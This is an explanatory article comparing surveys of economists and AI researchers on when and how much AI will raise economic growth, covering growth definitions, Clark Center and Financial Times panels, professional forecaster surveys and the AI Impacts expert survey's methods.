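# Economists and AI researchers on when AI will transform the economy: what surveys show

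## The quantities forecast and the groups asked

Economists and AI researchers have both tried to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy on a large scale, and over the past decade several teams have surveyed one profession or the other, or both. Economists usually answer with a rate, the percentage by which output will grow each year. AI researchers usually answer with a date, the year by which machines will be able to do all human work. Where people from both worlds do name a growth rate, the numbers are far apart. The median economist in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, both in the run-up to 2030 and in the run-up to 2050. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10% to 15%, and the essayist and former OpenAI researcher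 Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

Some of that gap may reflect differences in what people were asked to forecast rather than real disagreement. Output, productivity and the date of human-level AI are separate questions, and the same person could give a startling answer to one and an unremarkable answer to another.

### Growth rates and doubling times

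Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth" in these surveys normally means the yearly percentage change in real GDP. The equivalent for the whole planet is gross world product (GWP), which Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes as the number of people in the world times their average income, so total output grows when the population grows, even if nobody gets richer. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the countries at the technological frontier has risen by about 2% a year since 1900. With the population growing by 0.5% a year, total growth of 2.5% would roughly continue that trend.

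Growth compounds, so doubling times give a better feel for the differences than the rates do. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g, written as a decimal, is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28.1 | 1.3 |
| 3.5% | 20.1 | 1.4 |
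| 5.3% | 13.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% makes the economy double eight years sooner, which matters a great deal for pensions and public debt. Growth of 30% would still be a different kind of event, because the economy would double about ten times in the period it takes to double once at 2.5%. Published doubling times sometimes follow a slightly different convention. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios for the AI economy, pairs growth of 15% a year with a doubling every 4.5 years, while the formula above gives almost 5 and continuous compounding gives 4.6.

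Transformative growth means growth far above modern experience, but there is no agreed threshold for it. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean gross world product (GWP) growth of more than 30% a year. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth of about 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Some surveys use a threshold of 15% growth in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, that would be 36% growth, but it would not meet their definition because output would still be below its earlier peak.

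These thresholds are so high that a forecaster can expect AI to matter enormously without expecting any of them to be reached. If US growth doubled from 2.5% to 5%, most economists would be astonished, but growth would still be below every threshold. Even Amodei's figure of 10% to 15% is well below Davidson's threshold.

### What growth is made of

Output can grow because people work more, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same labor and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the last of these, and economists measure it as a remainder: the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard production function,

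Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, A is TFP, L is labor and K is capital. Taking logarithms and following each term through time turns it into the growth-accounting identity:

output growth = TFP growth + 0.7 × labor growth + 0.3 × capital growth

The weights are roughly the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. In an economy where TFP grows by 1% a year, labor by 0.5% and capital by 2.5%, output grows by 1 + 0.35 + 0.75 = 2.1%. If AI doubled TFP growth to 2% and nothing else changed, output would grow by 3.1%. For output to grow by 10%, TFP would have to grow by 8.9% a year if nothing else changed, or by a little under 7% if investment rose enough for capital to grow by 10% as well.

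Growth could also be fast with little change in TFP. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, L includes both workers and AI systems that can replace them. Companies can build such systems far faster than a population can grow. If L and K both grow by 30% a year and TFP stays constant, output also grows by 30% a year. A respondent who expects this and one who expects a burst of invention might give the same GDP forecast but very different TFP forecasts.

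Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is also often called growth. In the example it rises by 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6% a year, so 1%, 1.6% and 2.1% are all correct growth rates for the same economy. This makes published forecasts hard to compare. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen estimates of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is for TFP, while a figure of 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs is for labor productivity. The 30 comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI and is the total growth rate of world output in 2035, including growth that would have happened without AI. The model produces that figure under its default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally predict such growth in the United States over the next ten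 years.

Forecasts of GDP levels and growth rates are also easy to confuse. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that analyzes fiscal policy, projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which adds an average of only 0.15 percentage points to annual growth over ten years.

For jobs, the usual measure is the labor force participation rate (LFPR), the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It falls when people lose their jobs and stop looking for new ones, a change that barely affects the unemployment rate. If 60 out of 100 adults have jobs and 2 are looking for one, the LFPR is 62% and the unemployment rate, which counts only people in the labor force, is 3.2%. If five workers then lose their jobs to machines and give up looking, the LFPR falls to 57%, while the unemployment rate rises only to 3.5%. Retirement and longer schooling also lower the LFPR, however, so a forecast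 that it will decline may not be about AI.

### Capability, adoption and output

AI researchers have mostly answered questions about what machines will be able to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which most people call human-level AI, as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Both surveys also included a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two events should happen at about the same time.

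Other surveys set a lower threshold for a similarly named milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines human-level machine intelligence as machines performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, each better than the median person paid to do it in 2019. This definition leaves out the last tenth of tasks and does not mention cost. A forecast date for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition respondents were given.

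Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." By that standard, HLMI could arrive while every human worker still has their job. AI being able to do the work, firms using it for the work, and output rising are three separate events.

Bookkeeping shows how AI capability, adoption and effects on output can occur separately. The capability exists once a system can keep a company's books as reliably and cheaply as a bookkeeper. Adoption comes when companies let the system keep their books, after they have changed their software, satisfied their auditors and decided who is responsible for mistakes. The effect on output depends on what happens to the resources companies save. If the bookkeepers move to other productive work, the economy produces more than before. If they stay idle, the accounts cost less but output barely rises.

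Anthropic's middle scenario includes such a gap. By 2030, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most knowledge-work tasks without it, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. Karger and colleagues likewise told respondents that their descriptions of future AI covered only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems could delay its use. They counted an ability as achieved only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans. This excludes expensive one-off laboratory demonstrations, but respondents still had to judge any delays within firms and governments themselves.

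### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who gives a median (50th percentile) of 2.5% thinks growth is as likely to be above 2.5% as below it. Their 10th percentile is the figure they think growth has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and their 90th percentile is the figure they think it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. A forecaster can coherently give a median of 2.5% and a 90th percentile of 7% if their best guess is ordinary growth but they see a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%, well outside recent experience.

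To combine respondents' answers, Karger and colleagues take the median across respondents separately for each percentile in their main results. The group's "90th percentile" is therefore the typical respondent's optimistic case, and the most optimistic respondents' own 90th percentiles may be much higher. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a repeated survey known as LEAP, also plots the 10th and 90th percentiles of the individual experts' median forecasts. Those show how much the experts disagree with one another, not how unsure each of them is.

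A median across people also hides outliers by design. Five forecasters who answer 2%, 2.3%, 2.5%, 3% and 20% have a median of 2.5% and a mean of almost 6%. Grace and colleagues used another method to calculate dates from AI researchers' answers. They collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve for each respondent, and averaged the curves. Their headline year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year the middle respondent would name.

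All of these can be unconditional forecasts, in which respondents fold in everything they believe about AI, demography, wars and recessions, or conditional forecasts, in which they take some stated scenario as given. Karger and colleagues collected both, using slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability by 2030; in the rapid one AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. For averages, the two kinds of forecast fit together by simple arithmetic: the unconditional figure is the sum of the conditional figures, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. (For medians this holds only approximately.)

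Two forecasters can give the same unconditional growth forecast for very different reasons. In an invented example, one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 15% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2% if it does not, which averages to 2.6%. The other gives rapid progress a 60% chance but expects growth of only 3% if it happens and 2% otherwise, which also averages to 2.6%. The first doubts that rapid progress will happen, while the second thinks it probably will but would not raise GDP much.

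### Who the respondents are

The economists in these surveys tend to be people who already study technology. Karger and colleagues recruited people who had written about the economics of AI, researchers who study growth and technological change, and well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. They required a doctorate in economics or a related field and a job as an economist, and a job at a frontier AI company counted. LEAP's economists include highly cited authors on AI and technology, people who attend economics conferences on AI, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.

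Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. They point out that these researchers are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting, or at judging the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops.

"AI expert" is a looser label. Karger and colleagues apply it to research and engineering staff at AI companies and to AI policy researchers at US think tanks and similar institutions. It can therefore include a policy analyst who has never trained a model, but a university computer scientist who has published many machine-learning papers belongs to none of the survey's expert groups. LEAP has a separate category for computer scientists, but Murphy and colleagues assign people by their current employer, so someone they found through a highly cited academic paper who has since joined an AI company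 counts as industry.

Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting accuracy. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. The questions were largely geopolitical, so their scores are evidence of general judgment more than of knowledge of AI or growth theory. People of any profession can qualify, including economists and programmers.

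## What economists say when surveyed on their own

Organizers who poll only economists rarely ask for a growth rate. They usually ask a standing panel of professors whether they agree with a statement about AI. Surveys of bank and business forecasters collect growth rates but seldom mention AI. Published surveys therefore contain far more opinions on whether AI will raise growth than estimates of how much.

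### Two panels on AI and income growth

The poll closest to the subject is *AI and Growth*, from late 2025, by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school. The Center regularly polls more than 80 economists on a US and a European panel. It asked both panels whether adopting AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. Panelists answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The headline results weight each vote by that confidence.

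The US panel had already voted on a similar statement in 2023, in the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*. The 2023 statement, which covered a later period, was that the use of AI over ten years would substantially raise income growth in the two decades after that. The 2023 shares in the table are calculated from the 38 votes and confidence scores that the Clark Center published.

| Panel | Period of faster growth | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
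|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | About 2033 to 2053 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, late 2025 | Next ten years | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, late 2025 | Next ten years | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Very few of these economists reject the idea that AI will raise growth substantially. In 2023 William Nordhaus of Yale was the only one of the 38 to disagree. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's contribution is the lowest in Cunningham's list, voted "uncertain" that year. By late 2025 he had moved to "disagree," commenting that the applications needed for large growth effects "aren't around yet." Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought official statistics would probably understate them at first.

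The date of the expected effect was at least a decade earlier in the second US poll than in the first, yet 46% of the panel agreed both times. Perhaps the panel came to expect the effect sooner, or perhaps many panelists answer the general question of whether AI will matter for growth and pay little attention to the dates. A 2023 comment by Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, suggests the second explanation. He wrote that AI would most likely bring a very substantial increase in growth eventually, "but that may take longer than 10 years," although the poll's statement was about growth after the first ten years. The panel's membership also changed between the polls, so comparing the totals can't show which explanation is right.

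### What "agree" and "uncertain" can mean

The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines a "substantial" effect as one big enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved." The definition includes no number, so panelists have to supply their own. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed with the statement in late 2025 and thought AI was more likely than not to add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. On the Clark Center's European panel, Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics expected 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD expected somewhat higher growth, "but by an amount which is not that large," and said the answer depended on the word "substantial." Blanchard and Fatás might expect nearly the same increase.

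The word has no upper limit either. Ben Moll and Alex Imas, the economists who wrote the essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that 4% to 5% a year is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. Suppose that income per person would grow by 2% a year without AI, close to its long-run rate. One economist expects AI to add half a point, as in Blanchard's comment. Another expects total growth of 4.5%, in the middle of Moll and Imas's range, which comes to about 4% per person if the population grows by 0.5%. An average income of $100,000 would become, after ten years:

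- $121,900 without AI
- $128,000 on the first economist's forecast
- $148,000 on the second's

The second economist expects AI to add more than four times as much income as the first does, and both can tick "agree." So could a third who expects growth of 15% a year, which would bring the same income to about $405,000. "Strongly agree" doesn't separate them, because a person can be completely sure of a half-point rise.

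In 2023 the US panel also voted on the statement that AI would have a substantially bigger impact on income growth than the internet had had over the previous two decades. Eight of the 38 agreed, compared with 18 for the first statement, while 25 were uncertain and five disagreed, up from one. Three economists who had agreed that AI would raise growth substantially (Joseph Altonji, David Cutler and Carl Shapiro) disagreed that it would do more than the internet. Richard Thaler of Chicago doubted that AI would affect growth much, since the internet and the smartphone had not. Much of the agreement with the first statement therefore came from people who would not predict an effect larger than the internet's, and economists still dispute the internet's effect on trend productivity.

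Half the panel chose "uncertain," but the comments show that some of them still thought AI could have large effects. Maskin, who expected a very substantial rise in growth but was unsure of the date, voted "uncertain" in 2023. So did Thaler, who wrote "Seems unlikely but who knows?" David Autor of MIT gave the same answer because he thought AI might speed up scientific breakthroughs but might also cause social chaos. "Uncertain" was the best available answer for an economist who saw a wide range of possible outcomes, from damage to rapid growth.

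Weighting by confidence makes "uncertain" even harder to interpret. Thaler reported a confidence of 1. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford reported a 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain," because she had seen no convincing analysis of the effects on the whole economy. Hoxby's vote therefore counts ten times as much as Thaler's in the weighted total. The weights made little difference overall in 2023, when 47% agreed, 50% were uncertain and 3% disagreed before weighting.

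Income per person also doesn't show who gets the income. In comments to the Clark Center in late 2025, Judith Chevalier of Yale wrote only "On average!" James Stock of Harvard said that his answer was about national income, which includes corporate profits, and that he was less sure whether personal income would rise or fall.

### Newspaper surveys and the question of jobs

On 18 October 2026, the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to see significant gains in growth and productivity from AI over the next ten years. This result is mainly about how widely the gains will spread. An economist who expects enormous growth in the United States and China but little elsewhere would not be in the 54%,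 while one who expects a modest gain in fifteen countries might be.

"Significant" is as vague as "substantial." The same article cites World Bank figures for global productivity growth, which averaged about 1.4% a year in the 2000s and may average only 0.8% in the 2020s without a major technological change. If AI only restored the rate of the 2000s, it would add 0.6 percentage points a year. Many economists would call that significant, but it is far below the growth that Amodei or Aschenbrenner have in mind.

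An earlier *Financial Times* survey, which Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reported in January, had 183 respondents in China, Europe and the United States. Just 21% thought the US lead in productivity would shrink. We can't infer from this how fast they expected productivity to grow, because the US could keep its lead whether growth is slow or fast everywhere.

The *Wall Street Journal* chose sixteen economists already prominent in the debate for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (9 June 2026): a Nobel laureate, academics who work on AI and former government advisers. According to OODA Loop's summary, the economists expected AI to raise productivity in the near term, but only two expected more jobs. Some of the other fourteen may expect no change in jobs or have no view.

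Several of these polls include some of the same economists, so similar results partly reflect the same people's opinions. Jason Furman of Harvard was one of the sixteen, as were Acemoglu and Autor, according to MIT. Acemoglu, Autor and Stock are on the Clark Center's US panel, and Furman and Stock are on another panel that the center runs with the *Financial Times*.

A small change in wording can reverse an answer about jobs, as it can about growth. In May 2026 the Clark Center asked its US panel whether AI would cause a substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries within ten years. Erik Hurst of Chicago replied that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation without changing the unemployment rate. Stock also thought a fall in participation was more likely than a rise in unemployment. On the European panel, which had voted on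 a similar statement in late 2025, Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly believed that participation would fall. All three could reject the statement about unemployment and still expect AI to put many people out of work. Similarly, most respondents to the *Financial Times* survey of October did not expect lasting mass unemployment, but they may still have expected participation to fall.

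### Interest rates and short-run gains

In February 2026, AI's effect on growth came up in a dispute about monetary policy. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would raise productivity enough for the Fed to cut interest rates without overheating the economy. *FTxBooth* (2026) describes a snap poll about Warsh's positions among a panel of macroeconomists, most of them at US universities, that the Clark Center runs with the *Financial Times*. One item in the questionnaire (Clark Center, 2026) concerned the effect of the "AI boom" over two years on the neutral real interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows the economy.

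Nearly 60% of the 44 respondents thought the effect would be negligible, according to *Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco. Most expected AI to lower either inflation or the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, according to a news report on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC.

These answers are only indirect evidence about expected growth. In textbook models, the neutral rate rises when people expect faster growth, because households that expect to be richer save less and firms want to invest more. A panelist who thought investors would soon expect growth of 10% a year should therefore have predicted a large rise. Most evidently did not think investors' expectations would change that much by early 2028. But the question was about the overall effect, and opposing forces can cancel out. A panelist who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2040s might also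 well have given the same answer.

Economists outside universities are, if anything, more willing to predict near-term gains. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) surveyed chief economists from companies and public institutions between 19 November and 3 December 2025. According to TRENDS MENA, around four in five expected measurable improvements in productivity in the United States and China within two years, though a measurable improvement may be tiny. The National Association for Business Economics' *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) polled 151 of the association's members in September 2026. Selma Hepp, the survey's co-chair, described them as optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity and increasingly alert to the financial risks of paying for the infrastructure, but her summary did not include the size of the expected gain.

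### The forecasters who give numbers

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants work mainly at banks, consultancies and universities. Once a year it collects forecasts of average growth over the next ten years. In the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), with 37 participants, the median forecast for US real GDP growth was 2.1% a year, the same as a year earlier. Karger and colleagues' median economist expects slightly faster growth, at 2.5%.

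The median forecast for productivity growth rose from 1.6% to 1.8% a year. Together with the median GDP forecast, this implies that the forecasters cut their expectations for growth in hours worked from about 0.5% to 0.3%, so the change does not show up in the GDP figure. The increase would make output per hour only about 2% higher after ten years. The survey does not record how much of it the forecasters credit to AI, and its special question that quarter was about house prices.

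In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 participants expected growth of 2.1% to 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029. They also assigned probabilities to eleven ranges of growth for each year, so the survey can show whether a forecaster sees a small chance of an extraordinary outcome, but only through 2029. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that forecasters in the November round again expected continued growth and saw a low risk of contraction.

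The macroeconomists on the *Financial Times* panel gave a similar growth forecast on 30 November. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that their most common forecast for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later, and that the panel considered a collapse in AI-related spending the most likely cause. In near-term forecasts like these, AI matters first as an investment boom that could end, whatever its later effect on productivity may be.

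Among the questions in these surveys, only the Clark Center's 2023 statements look far enough ahead to show what an economist believes about 2045, and those had no numbers. An economist might expect growth of 2% a year until 2040, machines that can do all human work in that year, and growth of 20% afterwards. This person could disagree with the Clark Center's late-2025 statement and give the Philadelphia Fed a ten-year forecast of 2%, and would look like a firm skeptic in both surveys.

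The pollsters also did not ask when human-level AI would arrive, or what would happen to growth if it did. Each answer therefore mixes a belief about the technology with a belief about the economy. In late 2025, for example, Acemoglu commented that useful applications do not exist yet, and that complex organizations will need time to adopt them once they do. A vote of "disagree" does not show how much weight he puts on each belief, or whether much better AI would change his mind.

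## When AI researchers expect machines to do all human work

AI researchers have been answering surveys for a decade about when machines will be able to do everything that people do, a question that polls of economists seldom include. The main survey on it is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ*, a 2025 guide to the survey's methods from AI Impacts, the research group that runs it. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues found that, taken together, the respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They put the full automation of labor later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

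| Survey round | Human-level AI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The question about labor comes closest to what economists forecast, because it concerns occupations, and its answer is much less startling. A forecast that machines will become able to do every job in 2116 doesn't obviously conflict with an economist's forecast of ordinary growth until 2050. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the dates for human-level AI had been reported far more widely than those for full automation, so the public's impression of what AI researchers believe comes mostly from the earlier date.

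Only 7.6% of the respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

### How three answers become a date

Grace and colleagues put their timing questions in two forms, and each respondent saw only one. Half of the respondents named the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would be feasible within a stated number of years. Adamczewski published the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

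| Question | Human-level AI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The wording of the question greatly affected the forecasts. Researchers asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of existing typically said 20, while those asked for its probability after a given number of years typically did not reach 50% until 40 years.

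To combine the two halves, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Such a curve usually can't pass through three points exactly, but Adamczewski found that using an exact fit barely changes the overall result.

For full automation, the curves also have to extend well beyond the answers. The last year on the form was 2073, and the typical respondent in the half asked for probabilities gave only a 10% chance by then. The year in which that person's curve crosses 50% therefore depends mostly on the shape of gamma distributions.

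Averaging creates a bigger problem. Suppose one researcher is almost sure that full automation will become feasible around 2040, and another is almost sure that it will happen around 2160. The average of their curves stays close to 50% for more than a century, so a slight change in either person's answers could move the headline date by decades. The real answers partly follow this pattern. Adamczewski found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of researchers had probabilities near zero and another had probabilities near 100%. The averaged curve passes 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The headline date of 2116 therefore lies between the dates the two groups expect, and few researchers may hold it themselves.

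Adamczewski prefers to pool the two milestones and take the median curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. From the same survey answers, this produces a 50% date 26 years later than the headline date for one milestone and 43 years earlier than that for the other. The method is not obviously right, and Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence in pooling the questions and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

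### Seventy years between tasks and occupations

In their raw answers, respondents gave even odds of reaching one milestone within 20 years and the other within 70, so curve fitting did not create the gap between them. AI Impacts assigned respondents to questions at random, so the two questions did not go to different kinds of people.

Because occupations consist of tasks, the gap should be close to zero. Full automation could even come slightly earlier, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions.

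One possible explanation for the gap is that only the question about human-level AI told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption." A researcher who fears a war or a ban on AI research would therefore give a later date for full automation. But this can't explain much of the gap. The averaged curve for human-level AI reaches 50% in 2047, when the curve for full automation is still below 20%. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see a more than 60% chance that it will stop progress before then, because a 50% chance of human-level AI without disruption times a 40% chance of avoiding disruption is 20%. Almost anyone who thought disruption was that likely would probably account for it in their other answers too.

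The other difference is that respondents asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, before giving a date for full automation. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of the tasks they know. After the first round, AI Impacts' *Some survey results* reported that asking about specific jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts. But everyone who answered the question about all occupations had seen the list of jobs first, so the effect of the list can't be separated from the effect of the word "occupation." A future survey could separate the two by showing a random half of respondents the list before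 the question about tasks.

A third possible explanation, which would matter more to economists, is that the 69 years are the researchers' estimate of how long the economy takes to adopt human-level AI. The question told respondents to disregard adoption, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, is wrong to describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But some respondents may have allowed for adoption despite the instruction, since a question about surgeons brings to mind hospitals and licensing boards. It is impossible to tell from the survey how many did.

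Grace and colleagues also estimated this indirectly. They asked researchers how far their area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for human-level AI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously, but the evidence is weak because machines can't do all human work until the slowest area catches up, and the calculation describes the median area.

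### Dates since 2023

The forecast date for human-level AI changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues rather than the two used in 2022, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else. The forecast date for full automation went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average change of one year.

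Nobody has published a comparable survey since. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon," and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treated the 2023 survey as the newest large one. The dates of 2047 and 2116 therefore reflect what researchers thought in 2023.

Recent evidence suggests that a new survey would produce earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. These forecasts mostly covered only a year or two, however, and someone who underestimates next year's models can still be right about 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 if nobody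 deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. As recently as August, the group member with the earliest forecasts had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. However, the group consists of a few professional AI forecasters who have long expected rapid progress, and their milestone covers only one occupation.

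Larger groups have given later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents to one forecasting survey, with acknowledged simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, under a definition that excludes physical work. These figures can't be combined with the 2023 ones to show a trend because the respondents and definitions differ.

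Interviews reveal more of the reasoning behind such dates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed widely about when this would happen and how quickly.

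### From a date to a growth path

Even a firm date for human-level AI would not tell an economist how fast output will grow. Imagine two researchers who disagree only about adoption. Both expect human-level AI to become feasible at the end of 2047. Both think the economy would grow by 2% a year without it, which Karger and colleagues give as the typical medium-run forecast of government agencies and private forecasters. Both also think growth would reach 30% a year once machines did all the work they could.

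The first researcher expects adoption to take 20 years and follow an S-shaped curve, with machines doing 1% of the work they can do at the end of 2047, 50% at the end of 2057 and 99% at the end of 2067. Growth rises from 2% toward 30% in proportion to the share of this work that machines do. The second researcher expects companies to adopt the machines immediately. The third also expects immediate adoption, but doesn't expect machines to be capable of all human work until 2116.

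| Researcher's expectation | Growth in 2048 | Growth in 2050 | Growth in 2057 | Average growth, 2046–2050 | Economy in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in 2047, adopted over 20 years | 2.4% | 3.1% | 16% | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| Feasible in 2047, adopted at once | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18% | 3.4 |
| Feasible in 2116, adopted at once | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.6 |

The first researcher expects the economy to be growing by 16% a year by 2057, but forecasts almost the same growth before 2050 as the median economist, who expects 2.5%. The second researcher's forecast for the years before 2050 would have to be far from 2.5%. The first researcher's growth forecast up to 2050 is closer to the third's, although the first researcher's dates are closer to the second's.

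The second researcher's forecast is also very sensitive to the date. If the date moved from 2047 to 2051, average growth for 2046–2050 would fall from 18% to 2%. A person whose median date is just after the forecast period could therefore see a 40% chance that the machines will arrive before the period ends and still give an unremarkable median growth forecast. The 40% chance would show up in their 90th percentile.

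Forecasters have to make assumptions at three points to turn a predicted date for machines doing all human work into an economic growth rate. The survey of AI researchers covers hardly any of these assumptions.

- **From feasibility to use.** For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues counted something as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in less than a year. For full automation, it was enough that the machines "could be built." Somebody still has to build them in large numbers, and companies have to buy them. Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than workers, which gives companies a strong reason to hurry. On the other side, Karger and colleagues cite research showing that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change the economy as a whole. Both definitions also set aside work in which being human is itself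 an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so some paid work might remain human indefinitely.
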